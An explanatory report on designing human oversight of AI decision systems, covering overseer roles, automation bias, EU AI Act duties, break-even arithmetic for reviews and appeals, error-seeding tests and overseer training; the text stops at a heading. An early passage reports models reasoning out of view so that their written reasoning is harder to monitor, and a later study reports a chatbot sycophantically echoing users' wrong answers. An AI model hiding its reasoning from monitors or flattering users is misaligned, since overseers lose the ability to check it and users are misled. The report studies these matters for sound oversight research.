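# Designing AI oversight for people who cannot understand the system

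## Who oversees AI decisions and why they cannot understand the system

Human oversight of AI means that a person can check, approve, change or challenge a decision that an AI system makes or recommends. An overseer is anyone with this power, including the person the decision affects. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to suggest diagnoses, and social media companies to take down posts. Many laws permit these uses only if a human stays involved. A lay overseer does not understand how the system works, but may well be an expert in another field, such as medicine or law.

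A loan officer might see an application, a credit score and a recommendation to refuse. She can read the applicant's income, debts and payment history, but she cannot find out how the scoring model weighed them, because the bank rents the model from a vendor that keeps its workings secret and she has other files to get through. If she clicks to confirm the refusal, the bank can record that a person made the decision. If the model has counted a debt that the applicant paid off last year, nothing on her screen shows the mistake. The applicant would quickly notice it if someone told him which debt had counted against him.

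The bank could train the officer to recognize when to doubt the score. Or it could use procedures that expose the mistake without anyone having to judge the model, such as giving the applicant the reasons in a standard form, letting him appeal, and comparing a second assessment of the file with the first. There is now a fair amount of evidence from credit, bail, medicine and content moderation on which strategy works better and under what conditions.

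### Three kinds of overseer

The loan officer is a professional who decides with AI advice, as is a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a judge with a risk score in the file. A reviewer comes in after the system has produced its decision, such as an employee who hears complaints about automatically removed posts or an auditor who goes through a system's logs. A third kind of overseer is the person affected, who usually knows the least about the system but the most about the facts of the case.

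Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, sorts overseers by their influence on the outcome. First-degree overseers can change the system's initial output, so their judgment is part of the decision itself. Second-degree overseers can only correct a decision that already exists, through reviews, audits and appeals. A system can have both kinds. At Meta, moderators who make the initial decision on whether to remove a post are first-degree overseers, while the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against such decisions, is a second-degree overseer of both the moderators and the software.

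Two groups fit this scheme awkwardly. Developers of a fully automated system never see individual cases, but they decide thousands of them in advance when they set, for instance, how likely fraud must be before the system blocks a card payment. Laux would judge case by case whether such developers count as overseers. The person affected by a decision has no separate place in the scheme. She can trigger second-degree oversight, but someone else then decides.

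The two roles call for different skills. A doctor who works with a system that recommends treatments has to know medicine and how to handle the system. An auditor of that system may not need a full medical education, but may need a good deal of statistics to detect bias across many patients. The two also face different pressures, since the doctor may be short of time and an outside auditor may want the developer to hire him again next year.

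### Why the gap in understanding will last

Even the developers of the most advanced AI systems are not close to understanding them, so overseers cannot count on better tools or courses to close the gap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its research on the inner workings of language models, by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Its interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved toward work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025)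 calls ambitious reverse-engineering.

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person without technical training can at least read that text. But Lindsey also writes that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is responding by building monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These may help specialists a great deal, but they will not give a caseworker an understanding of the model.

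Many of the scores that banks and courts use are far simpler than a language model, and the obstacle to understanding them is more often secrecy. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, preserves some of that secrecy. Under the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system's original supplier must give technical information to another company that takes over its legal role, for instance by substantially modifying the system, but trade secrets remain protected. An organisation that only uses a high-risk system receives instructions for use. These must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may do worse and, where applicable, information to help users interpret its output. These instructions are useful to an overseer, but they describe how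 the system performs and leave out most of how it works.

Limited time and staff turnover make the system even harder for overseers to understand. Laux notes that overseers may lack the time to form their own judgment, or may get tired and bored. When trained employees leave, the organisation loses their training. Laux sees a related drawback in rotating auditors, which he otherwise favours because it keeps them independent: each new auditor has to build up experience again. Developers also retrain the system on new data while it is in use, so what an overseer has learned about its weaknesses may be wrong a few months later.

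A more basic difficulty would remain even if systems were fully open. Ben Green of the University of Michigan describes it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one, so the staff end up with a harder job than before. If that is right, the gap between the staff and the system grows as systems improve.

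### How overseers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Green describes two forms. In an omission error, the overseer fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when the loan officer overlooks a forged payslip that the software did not flag. In a commission error, she follows the system's wrong advice even though the evidence in front of her contradicts it, as when she refuses an applicant because his score was low, although his file plainly shows that he can pay.

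People over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. Researchers often call the attitude behind under-reliance algorithm aversion, a preference for human forecasts even after seeing the algorithm do better. The same person can do both on different files in one afternoon. Reducing over-reliance can also make under-reliance worse, since a bank officer who has been warned about bad scores may start to override good ones. Designers therefore have to measure separately how many of the system's errors an overseer corrects and how many of its right answers she overrides.

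Laux draws on experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker among people with forecasting expertise, and when participants had to choose between the algorithm's advice and their own judgment. Laux infers that untrained overseers will tend to defer too much, while experts may reduce their accuracy by trusting themselves too much. He also expects untrained reviewers to defer more when choosing between an AI's prediction and another person's than when defending their own view. These inferences come from laboratory tasks, and researchers still dispute the evidence on such biases. Laux thinks testing a particular system in its own setting will be more informative than any general conclusion.

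### Green's survey of oversight policies

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that oversight works. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare.

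Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. These restrictions are modeled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and twelve of the twenty documents explicitly let people request human intervention after an automated decision. Fourteen documents stress that human decision-makers keep their discretion and may depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green finds three recurring ideas: the overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information rather than rely on the algorithm alone.

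Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Organizations can easily satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Giving people discretion does not help much if they use it badly, and Green reads most of the research as showing that they do. Police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically in harmful ways. As for understanding, he cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and one in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its errors.

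The second objection is political, and would hold even if overseers became much better at their work. Promising human oversight makes a doubtful algorithm look safe to adopt, and shifts blame to the people using it when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it, and so did the police chief, who cited "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to buy and deploy the tool were more responsible than the detective.

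The Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* was confused. The court held in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. COMPAS estimates the chance of a new arrest within two years. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But as Green observes, a score is useless if it may never change a sentence. If it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify that influence, and the judge's discretion doesn't establish that the score is either useful or good enough.

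Green proposes replacing human oversight policies with institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited. Other uses would depend on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Humans should decide alone if the decision requires high discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm if it is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion. In mixed cases, humans should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only where research shows that it improves their decisions. The agency would also need evidence for any human oversight it plans, first from experiments with lay people, then from experiments with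 the practitioners who will use the system, and then from monitoring once the system is running. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a process like this for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the City Council approves it.

The evidence behind the first objection concerns mainly first-degree overseers, people who look at a prediction and decide whether to follow it. Green mentions an exception, an evaluation of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He dismisses after-the-fact human intervention in a single paragraph, partly by assuming that reviewers will judge algorithms as badly as everybody else. That assumption may be wrong when the reviewer gets a new fact to judge, such as proof that a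 debt was paid. Laux points out a limit to the demand for evidence. Deaths and injuries are an uncontroversial benchmark, but people must agree on what a fair decision is before anyone can show that overseers protect fundamental rights.

### The case for each strategy

The strongest argument for training overseers is that they are present when the decision is made. A loan officer sees every file, including those of applicants who would never complain, and she can stop a mistake before anyone loses a house. She may also know things that the data leave out, and the Allegheny result suggests that staff can sometimes use such knowledge. Green is sceptical of human oversight, but he calls how good it could become an open empirical question and lists training among the measures that deserve evaluation. Researchers have since run trials of training with physicians. In the older research that Green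 cites, however, training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it.

Oversight that needs no such skill has a different advantage in that it relies on what people already know. An applicant knows that he paid a debt, and a reviewer can compare a receipt with a record without knowing how the model works. An appeal form also still works when staff change, the vendor keeps its system secret, or the developer retrains the model, all of which make training less effective. The approach rests on an old idea from democratic theory, which Laux calls institutionalised distrust. For example, a legal system puts twelve people on a jury instead of trying to make each juror incorruptible. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this idea: written justification, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, limits on what any one institution may decide, accountability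 that courts can enforce, and transparency.

Appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and Green notes that many of them will have neither the means nor the knowledge to appeal. Those who do appeal may wait a long time for a remedy. Standard explanations and second opinions avoid the delay, but they work only if the reader uses them sensibly, which reintroduces the problem of automation bias.

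The strategies overlap somewhat. Green finds it promising to make people commit to a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Like training, this measure acts on the professional at the moment of decision, but it requires no new knowledge. His institutional oversight is also closer to the second strategy than it may look, because city councillors are themselves lay overseers. They judge the agency's evidence, and they do not need to understand the algorithm to ask for it.

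### What the EU AI Act requires

European law leans toward the first strategy, though less firmly than it did before the summer of 2026. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as credit and justice. Providers, meaning the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In Osborne Clarke's text, the design must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

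- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt

An overseer could do all of this without knowing how the model computes its answer. Understanding a system's capacities and limitations means knowing what it does well and badly, which the instructions for use are supposed to state. In that respect, Article 14 is more realistic than the policies that call for insight into how the algorithm works. But it contains no test of whether overseers catch errors. Laux similarly complained that the 2021 draft required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from a distance, the Act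 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not explicitly require deployers to have an overseer in the first place, which the legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, calls an essential defect. The commentary still concludes that the duty exists, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. The person affected gets much less from these provisions. When a high-risk system of the kinds listed in the Act's Annex III makes or supports a decision about someone, the deployer must tell that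 person that it is using the system.

A separate rule, Article 4, deals with AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It applies to AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. The original version, the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, replaced this duty. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

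Germany's Federal Network Agency says in its guidance *AI literacy* that firms don't have to use a standard course or obtain a certificate. A lack of literacy can still count as a breach of a firm's duty of care, especially if harm results, so the agency advises firms to keep records of the measures they take. The EU AI Act's definition of literacy mentions affected persons alongside providers and deployers, but the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate or use the system on the organisation's behalf. It doesn't require anyone to teach affected persons, such as loan applicants.

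The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit how far Article 14 and neighbouring rules apply to AI in certain products where EU product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. The larger change is the delay to the high-risk duties. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts this delay at 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The guide also states that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, which is hard to reconcile with its weakening of Article 4, a provision that was in force. Until December 2027, a European bank has to support its loan officer's AI literacy, but the AI Act does not oblige it to give her the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 describes.

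## Setting the target for oversight and testing whether it is met

The AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no figure that a bank could use to check its loan officer's performance. To set one, a designer has to weigh the wrong decisions that the overseer corrects against the right decisions that she changes for the worse. This requires three rates. The system's error rate, e, is the share of its decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong decisions that the overseer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the system's right decisions that she changes for the worse.

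### When review does more good than harm

An overseer who reviews every decision corrects a share d × e of them and spoils a share f × (1 − e). If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her review helps only when

d × e > f × (1 − e)

A hypothetical lender makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, of which 30,000 (3%) are wrong. If its reviewers override 2% of the 970,000 right decisions, they introduce 19,400 new errors, so they have to correct about 65% of the original errors just to break even. If they correct only 40%, or 12,000, the lender has paid for a million reviews that raised its error rate from 3% to 3.74%.

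The same condition can be written as d/f > (1 − e)/e, so the ratio of the catch rate to the false override rate has to exceed the odds that a decision is right. Those odds are about 32 to 1 at a 3% error rate and 99 to 1 at 1%. If f stays at 2%, even a reviewer who catches every error does net harm when the system's error rate is below about 2%. Green's worry that better systems are harder to oversee therefore applies even to reviewers whose skill never declines.

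A designer can solve this problem by sending reviewers cases in which errors are common. Suppose a second model flags 5% of the lender's cases, and these contain 60% of the errors. (A designer might build such a flag by running several models and flagging the cases on which they disagree.) The reviewers now see 50,000 files, of which 18,000 are wrong and 32,000 right. If they catch 55% of the errors and still override 2% of the right decisions, they correct 9,900 decisions and wrongly change 640 right ones. Reviewers who know that a file is suspect may override more freely, but f, the share of right decisions they override, would have to reach about 31% before they did more harm than good.

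These results depend on how well the flag picks out files with errors. If it picked files at random, the 50,000 would contain only 1,500 errors, and the same reviewers would correct 825 wrong decisions and change 970 correct ones to wrong ones. Even the good flag leaves 12,000 errors in files that no reviewer opens.

The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. If leaving an error in place does k times as much harm as spoiling a right decision, the left side of the formula becomes k × d × e. The reviewers who catch 40% then do net good once k exceeds about 1.6. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, gives two contrasting examples. If a bank wrongly flags a payment as fraud, a customer is annoyed, but if a hospital misses a breast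 cancer, the patient may die. The guidance suggests telling overseers which kind of mistake to watch for, which in effect means telling them k.

### How many errors appeals can remedy

An appeal corrects an error only if four things happen in a row. The person affected has to notice the error and contest it, a reviewer has to reverse the decision, and the organisation has to carry out the reversal. So

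share of errors remedied = share noticed × share contested × share reversed × share implemented

where each share refers to the errors that got through the step before. The product is the catch rate of the appeals process as a whole.

Suppose that applicants notice 60% of the invented lender's 30,000 errors, contest 20% of those they notice, and win 50% of those they contest, and that the lender carries out 90% of the reversals. Applicants then notice 18,000 errors, contest 3,600, and win 1,800 appeals, and the lender corrects 1,620 errors, or 5.4% of the total. People also contest right decisions. If they contest 1% of the 970,000 right decisions, reviewers wrongly reverse a tenth of those, and the lender again carries out 90% of the reversals, 873 right decisions become wrong. Appeals still reduce the number of errors by 747 overall, because so few right decisions are contested.

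The lender in this example reversed 2,770 of 13,300 contested decisions, so it would report a reversal rate of about 21%. Nobody could work out how many errors remain from that rate alone, or from the appeal figures that social media platforms publish.

The table compares the three designs. Its last two columns count in units of the cheaper mistake, and it leaves out the reviewers' wages.

| Design | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net gain, equal costs | Net gain if an uncorrected error costs double | Net gain if a spoiled decision costs double |
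|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case, 40% catch rate | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 19,400 | −7,400 | +4,600 | −26,800 |
| Review of flagged cases | 50,000 | 9,900 | 640 | +9,260 | +19,160 | +8,620 |
| Appeals | 13,300 | 1,620 | 873 | +747 | +2,367 | −126 |

Because the rates at each step are multiplied together, improving the weakest step can increase the total most. Doubling the share contested from 20% to 40% would double the errors remedied to 3,240, while perfect implementation would raise them only to 1,800. However, some errors can never enter the chain. An applicant who wrongly receives a loan has no reason to complain, so 60% would be far too high for the first step at a lender whose errors are mostly bad approvals.

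### Four conditions for effective oversight

The formulas show how good overseers have to be, but not what would make them that good. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would put it right.
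- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and follow it through, which she can't if she is exhausted or the work is so dull that her mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and no other interest outweighs this.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also argue that epistemic access, causal power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, an organisation that withholds any of them from its overseer can't fairly blame her for what the system does. In Green's account, the Detroit officers were blamed in roughly this way.

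Sterz and colleagues hold that training could in principle help with all four. Overseers who have practised on a system's mistakes may recognize them later. They can also learn to notice when their attention is slipping, to carry out particular interventions, and to understand what their role requires. But most of this is learning to use what the organisation must already have provided. A loan officer may learn in a course that the scoring model sometimes counts old debts, but she will find out that a particular applicant paid his off last year only if the procedure gives her access to his receipt. The organisation must also give her the authority to override the model and enough time to use it, such as twenty minutes per file. Causal power therefore comes almost entirely from design, while epistemic access comes from both, since design supplies the facts and training supplies some of the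 skill to read them.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they faced several obstacles, and better training would have removed only one of them. As EDPS recounts, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

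Good intentions are also hard to train when they conflict with the employer's interests. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system not designed to do so, and others saw none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and EDPS reports that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were stated or only implied. Making overseers answer for their decisions may help, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can backfire. An overseer who has to file a report every time she overrides the system may leave a wrong output alone to avoid the report.

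### The 2026 framework and the problem of rare errors

An overseer could meet all four conditions and still spoil more decisions than she corrects, so a designer also needs to look at outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she also leaves the good outputs alone, so that she and the system can do better together than either would separately. A lender that reviews every case needs something close to synergy, because the system was right in so many of the files its reviewers open.

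The framework separates the task from its oversight, and divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a lender's officer would review individual files. In the systemic layer, an analyst would look for patterns across thousands of decisions and have the model retrained or redesigned. In the compliance layer, someone would enforce legal and contractual duties. The systemic layer is easy to undervalue. If one faulty data feed caused 6,000 of the invented lender's errors, repairing it would prevent them all without any reviewer overriding a correct decision.

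Within each layer, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information does not reach the overseer, or because she does not notice it or misreads it. Intervention can fail because she lacks the authority or skill, or because no workable action is available. Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what showed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The template is good for finding such gaps before launch, but it does not measure how many errors overseers catch.

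Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until it seems strong enough to act on. The catch rate and false override rate in the break-even formula therefore move together. In a textbook version of the theory, the strength of the evidence against a decision follows one bell curve for right decisions and another, overlapping curve of equal width for wrong ones. If the curves' centres are two standard deviations apart, a reviewer who overrides 2% of right decisions will catch about 48% of errors. If she demands stronger evidence and overrides only 0.5% of right decisions, she will catch about 28%. At the invented lender, the stricter standard is better because she would correct about 8,500 errors and spoil 4,850 right decisions, instead of correcting 14,400 and spoiling 19,400. A warning about automation bias may only change how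 much evidence she demands, which raises or lowers both rates together. To raise the catch rate while lowering the false override rate, she needs better information or more skill.

People also shift their standard without being told to, depending on how common errors are. Airport screeners look for weapons that hardly ever appear, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare in experiments, people usually find a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms. In one simulated baggage task, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too. A laboratory test in which half the cases are wrong will therefore tend to overstate the share of errors the same people would catch at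 work, where perhaps 3% of cases are wrong.

### How to test an oversight design

An organisation can check its oversight with a checklist or an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what a checklist for Article 14 might contain, such as whether the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much. An auditor can check this easily, but it does not show whether the overseer catches errors. An experiment can show that, but it takes time, money and expertise, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

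The EDPS's 2025 guidance called for standard measures of how well oversight works. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes tracking the error detection rate and how often overseers override the system, but sets no threshold for either. An organisation can calculate one with the break-even formula once it has estimates of e, d and f, which it can get from seeded errors, a comparison group, logged overrides and an independent second look at a random sample.

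Seeded errors are known mistakes that the tester mixes in with ordinary cases. Many airports already use them. A system called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, shows the screener whether she caught it, and records her hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

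The method works only if the seeded errors look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. About 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% when the system projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag. Screeners who spot a fake because it looks fake will score better than they would against real weapons. A lender could avoid some of this by copying mistakes it has made, like the paid-off debt, and by seeding them sparingly so that errors stay about as rare as usual. The lender also has to withdraw each seeded mistake before it affects an applicant.

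Seeded errors might also keep overseers alert, which is one reason airports use them, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such trials did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. They are more dependable as a measurement, though they cover only the kinds of mistake the tester thought of, and they measure d but not f. To measure f, the tester also needs cases in which someone has verified that the system was right.

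The precision of the result depends on how many errors the tester seeds. With 100 seeded errors and a catch rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±10 points. Halving the margin takes 400 errors. With 100 seeded errors per group, a comparison of officers who took a course with officers who did not has a margin of about ±14 points, which is too wide to detect an increase in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. The false override rate needs even more data because it applies to 970,000 right decisions. An estimate of 2% from 1,000 verified cases has a margin of roughly ±0.9 points, or about 8,400 wrongly overridden decisions either way. These margins assume independent judgments, so the real uncertainty would be larger if only three officers handled all the test cases.

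A comparison group shows what would have happened without the oversight. The lender could randomly let the system's decision stand in some cases and send others to a reviewer, then have independent assessors count the errors in both groups. This tests the break-even condition directly, but assessors would have to check more than 9,000 files in each group to reliably detect the rise from 3% to 3.74% in the earlier example. Where the law requires human review of every case, the lender can compare two forms of review instead. The EDPS checklist also includes periodically testing operators without the system's support to see what they can still do alone.

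Overrides are easy to log, but their rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers judge. The lender's harmful reviewers, with d at 40% and f at 2%, override 3.14% of decisions, while perfect reviewers would override 3%. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. EDPS takes this as a reason to question how independent their judgment was, and it may be, but the figure can't settle the question. A log becomes informative when it also records the reason for each override and what later turned out to be true.

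The remaining method is an independent second look, in which assessors take a random sample of finished cases, including ones that nobody overrode, and judge them without seeing what the system or the first overseer decided. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. For the lender, that would mean 100,000 files with about 3,000 errors, far more than it needs, since about 3,300 files would contain about 100 errors. At an agency that makes 2,000 decisions a year, 10% would yield about six errors, too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate. It makes more sense to decide how many errors one hopes to find and calculate the sample size from that.

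Assessors make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark 2% of correct decisions as errors, they will add almost 20,000 false errors per million decisions to the 30,000 real ones, so a third person or a hard fact such as a bank receipt has to settle disagreements. EDPS points out that harm may already have happened by the time assessors review a decision, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no remedy from the review.

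All of these estimates go out of date. The EDPS checklist tells organisations to re-evaluate oversight whenever they update the system. Langer and colleagues say it is still an open question how often to repeat the experiments and whether a change of staff should trigger a new round.

### A three-month study of oversight interfaces

Most tests of oversight last an hour or two in a laboratory, where boredom has little time to set in. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Besides their usual teaching, each tutor had to read at least five anonymized conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops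 after six and twelve weeks, and gave out four questionnaires.

The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it. They also found it repetitive, felt cut off from the students, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. One said the task "is time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week nine the researchers introduced six changes, drawing on earlier workshops (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) in which people had checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, receive comments on their feedback, and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions once, mainly telling it to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints.

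The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best, because the filter let them choose which conversations to read and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. Their ratings of how competent they felt all rose except one, which stayed the same. However, only one tutor rated the work as more connected to other people than before, possibly because the sharing page had made the others notice what was missing. Tutors still doubted at the end whether their feedback mattered. They had very little causal power, one of the four conditions, and changing the interface could not give them more.

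The evidence is thin because the study had only eight tutors, who used the new interface for about three weeks, and no comparison group that kept the old one. The researchers also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study shows how oversight work feels over a term but not whether the changes made it more accurate.

It did find that the tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One noticed that he had criticized something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but that the teaching team, or whoever deploys or provides the system, has to decide what the standard is. Until someone does, the tutors' catch rate has no definite value, because two tutors can read the same answer and disagree about whether it contains an error.

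## Training overseers to judge AI advice

Article 26 of the AI Act will oblige organisations to assign oversight to trained people, but it does not specify what the training should cover. There are at least four options. A course in general AI literacy teaches a loan officer what AI systems can do, why they make mistakes and how people come to trust them too much, in the hope that she will examine every output more carefully. Practice on cases the system got wrong gets her used to checking. A tutorial on one model's weak spots tells her which of its outputs to check. Further training in the task itself, such as reading accounts, lets her reach her own answer and notice when the system's differs.

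Different kinds of training should affect the catch rate and the false override rate differently. A general warning may raise both, while a good tutorial or greater skill in the task could raise the catch rate alone. Practice on failures should help if it gets the overseer to open the records and the records contain the answer.

### General AI literacy

A short lesson can change how people rate their own knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training, and a comparison group of 133 did not. The players rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, against 51.4 in the comparison group, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Trust in AI fell in both groups, so the lesson cannot explain all of the decline.

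An employer needs to know what people do after a lesson, which self-ratings don't measure. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how much lay people relied on a model after a lesson. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The researchers did not expect two hours to produce stable expertise, and they recommend measuring behaviour as well as using self-reports.

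Better behaviour does not always lead to better decisions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, gave 60 adults with little experience of chatbots survival puzzles that involved ranking items by importance. Each person ranked the items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final one. They did two puzzles before training and two after. Everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. One group then learned general rules for writing prompts, and the other learned to counter sycophancy, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism.

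Neither group's final rankings improved. The sycophancy training lowered the odds that the chatbot would put a user's wrong items exactly where the user had ranked them (by about three quarters relative to the other group), but the chatbot repeated just as many of the wrong items. People who started with worse rankings also got worse advice. If an overseer tells a chatbot what she thinks before asking for its opinion, it may therefore repeat her mistakes, and a literacy course only partly protects her from this.

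### Two trials with trained physicians

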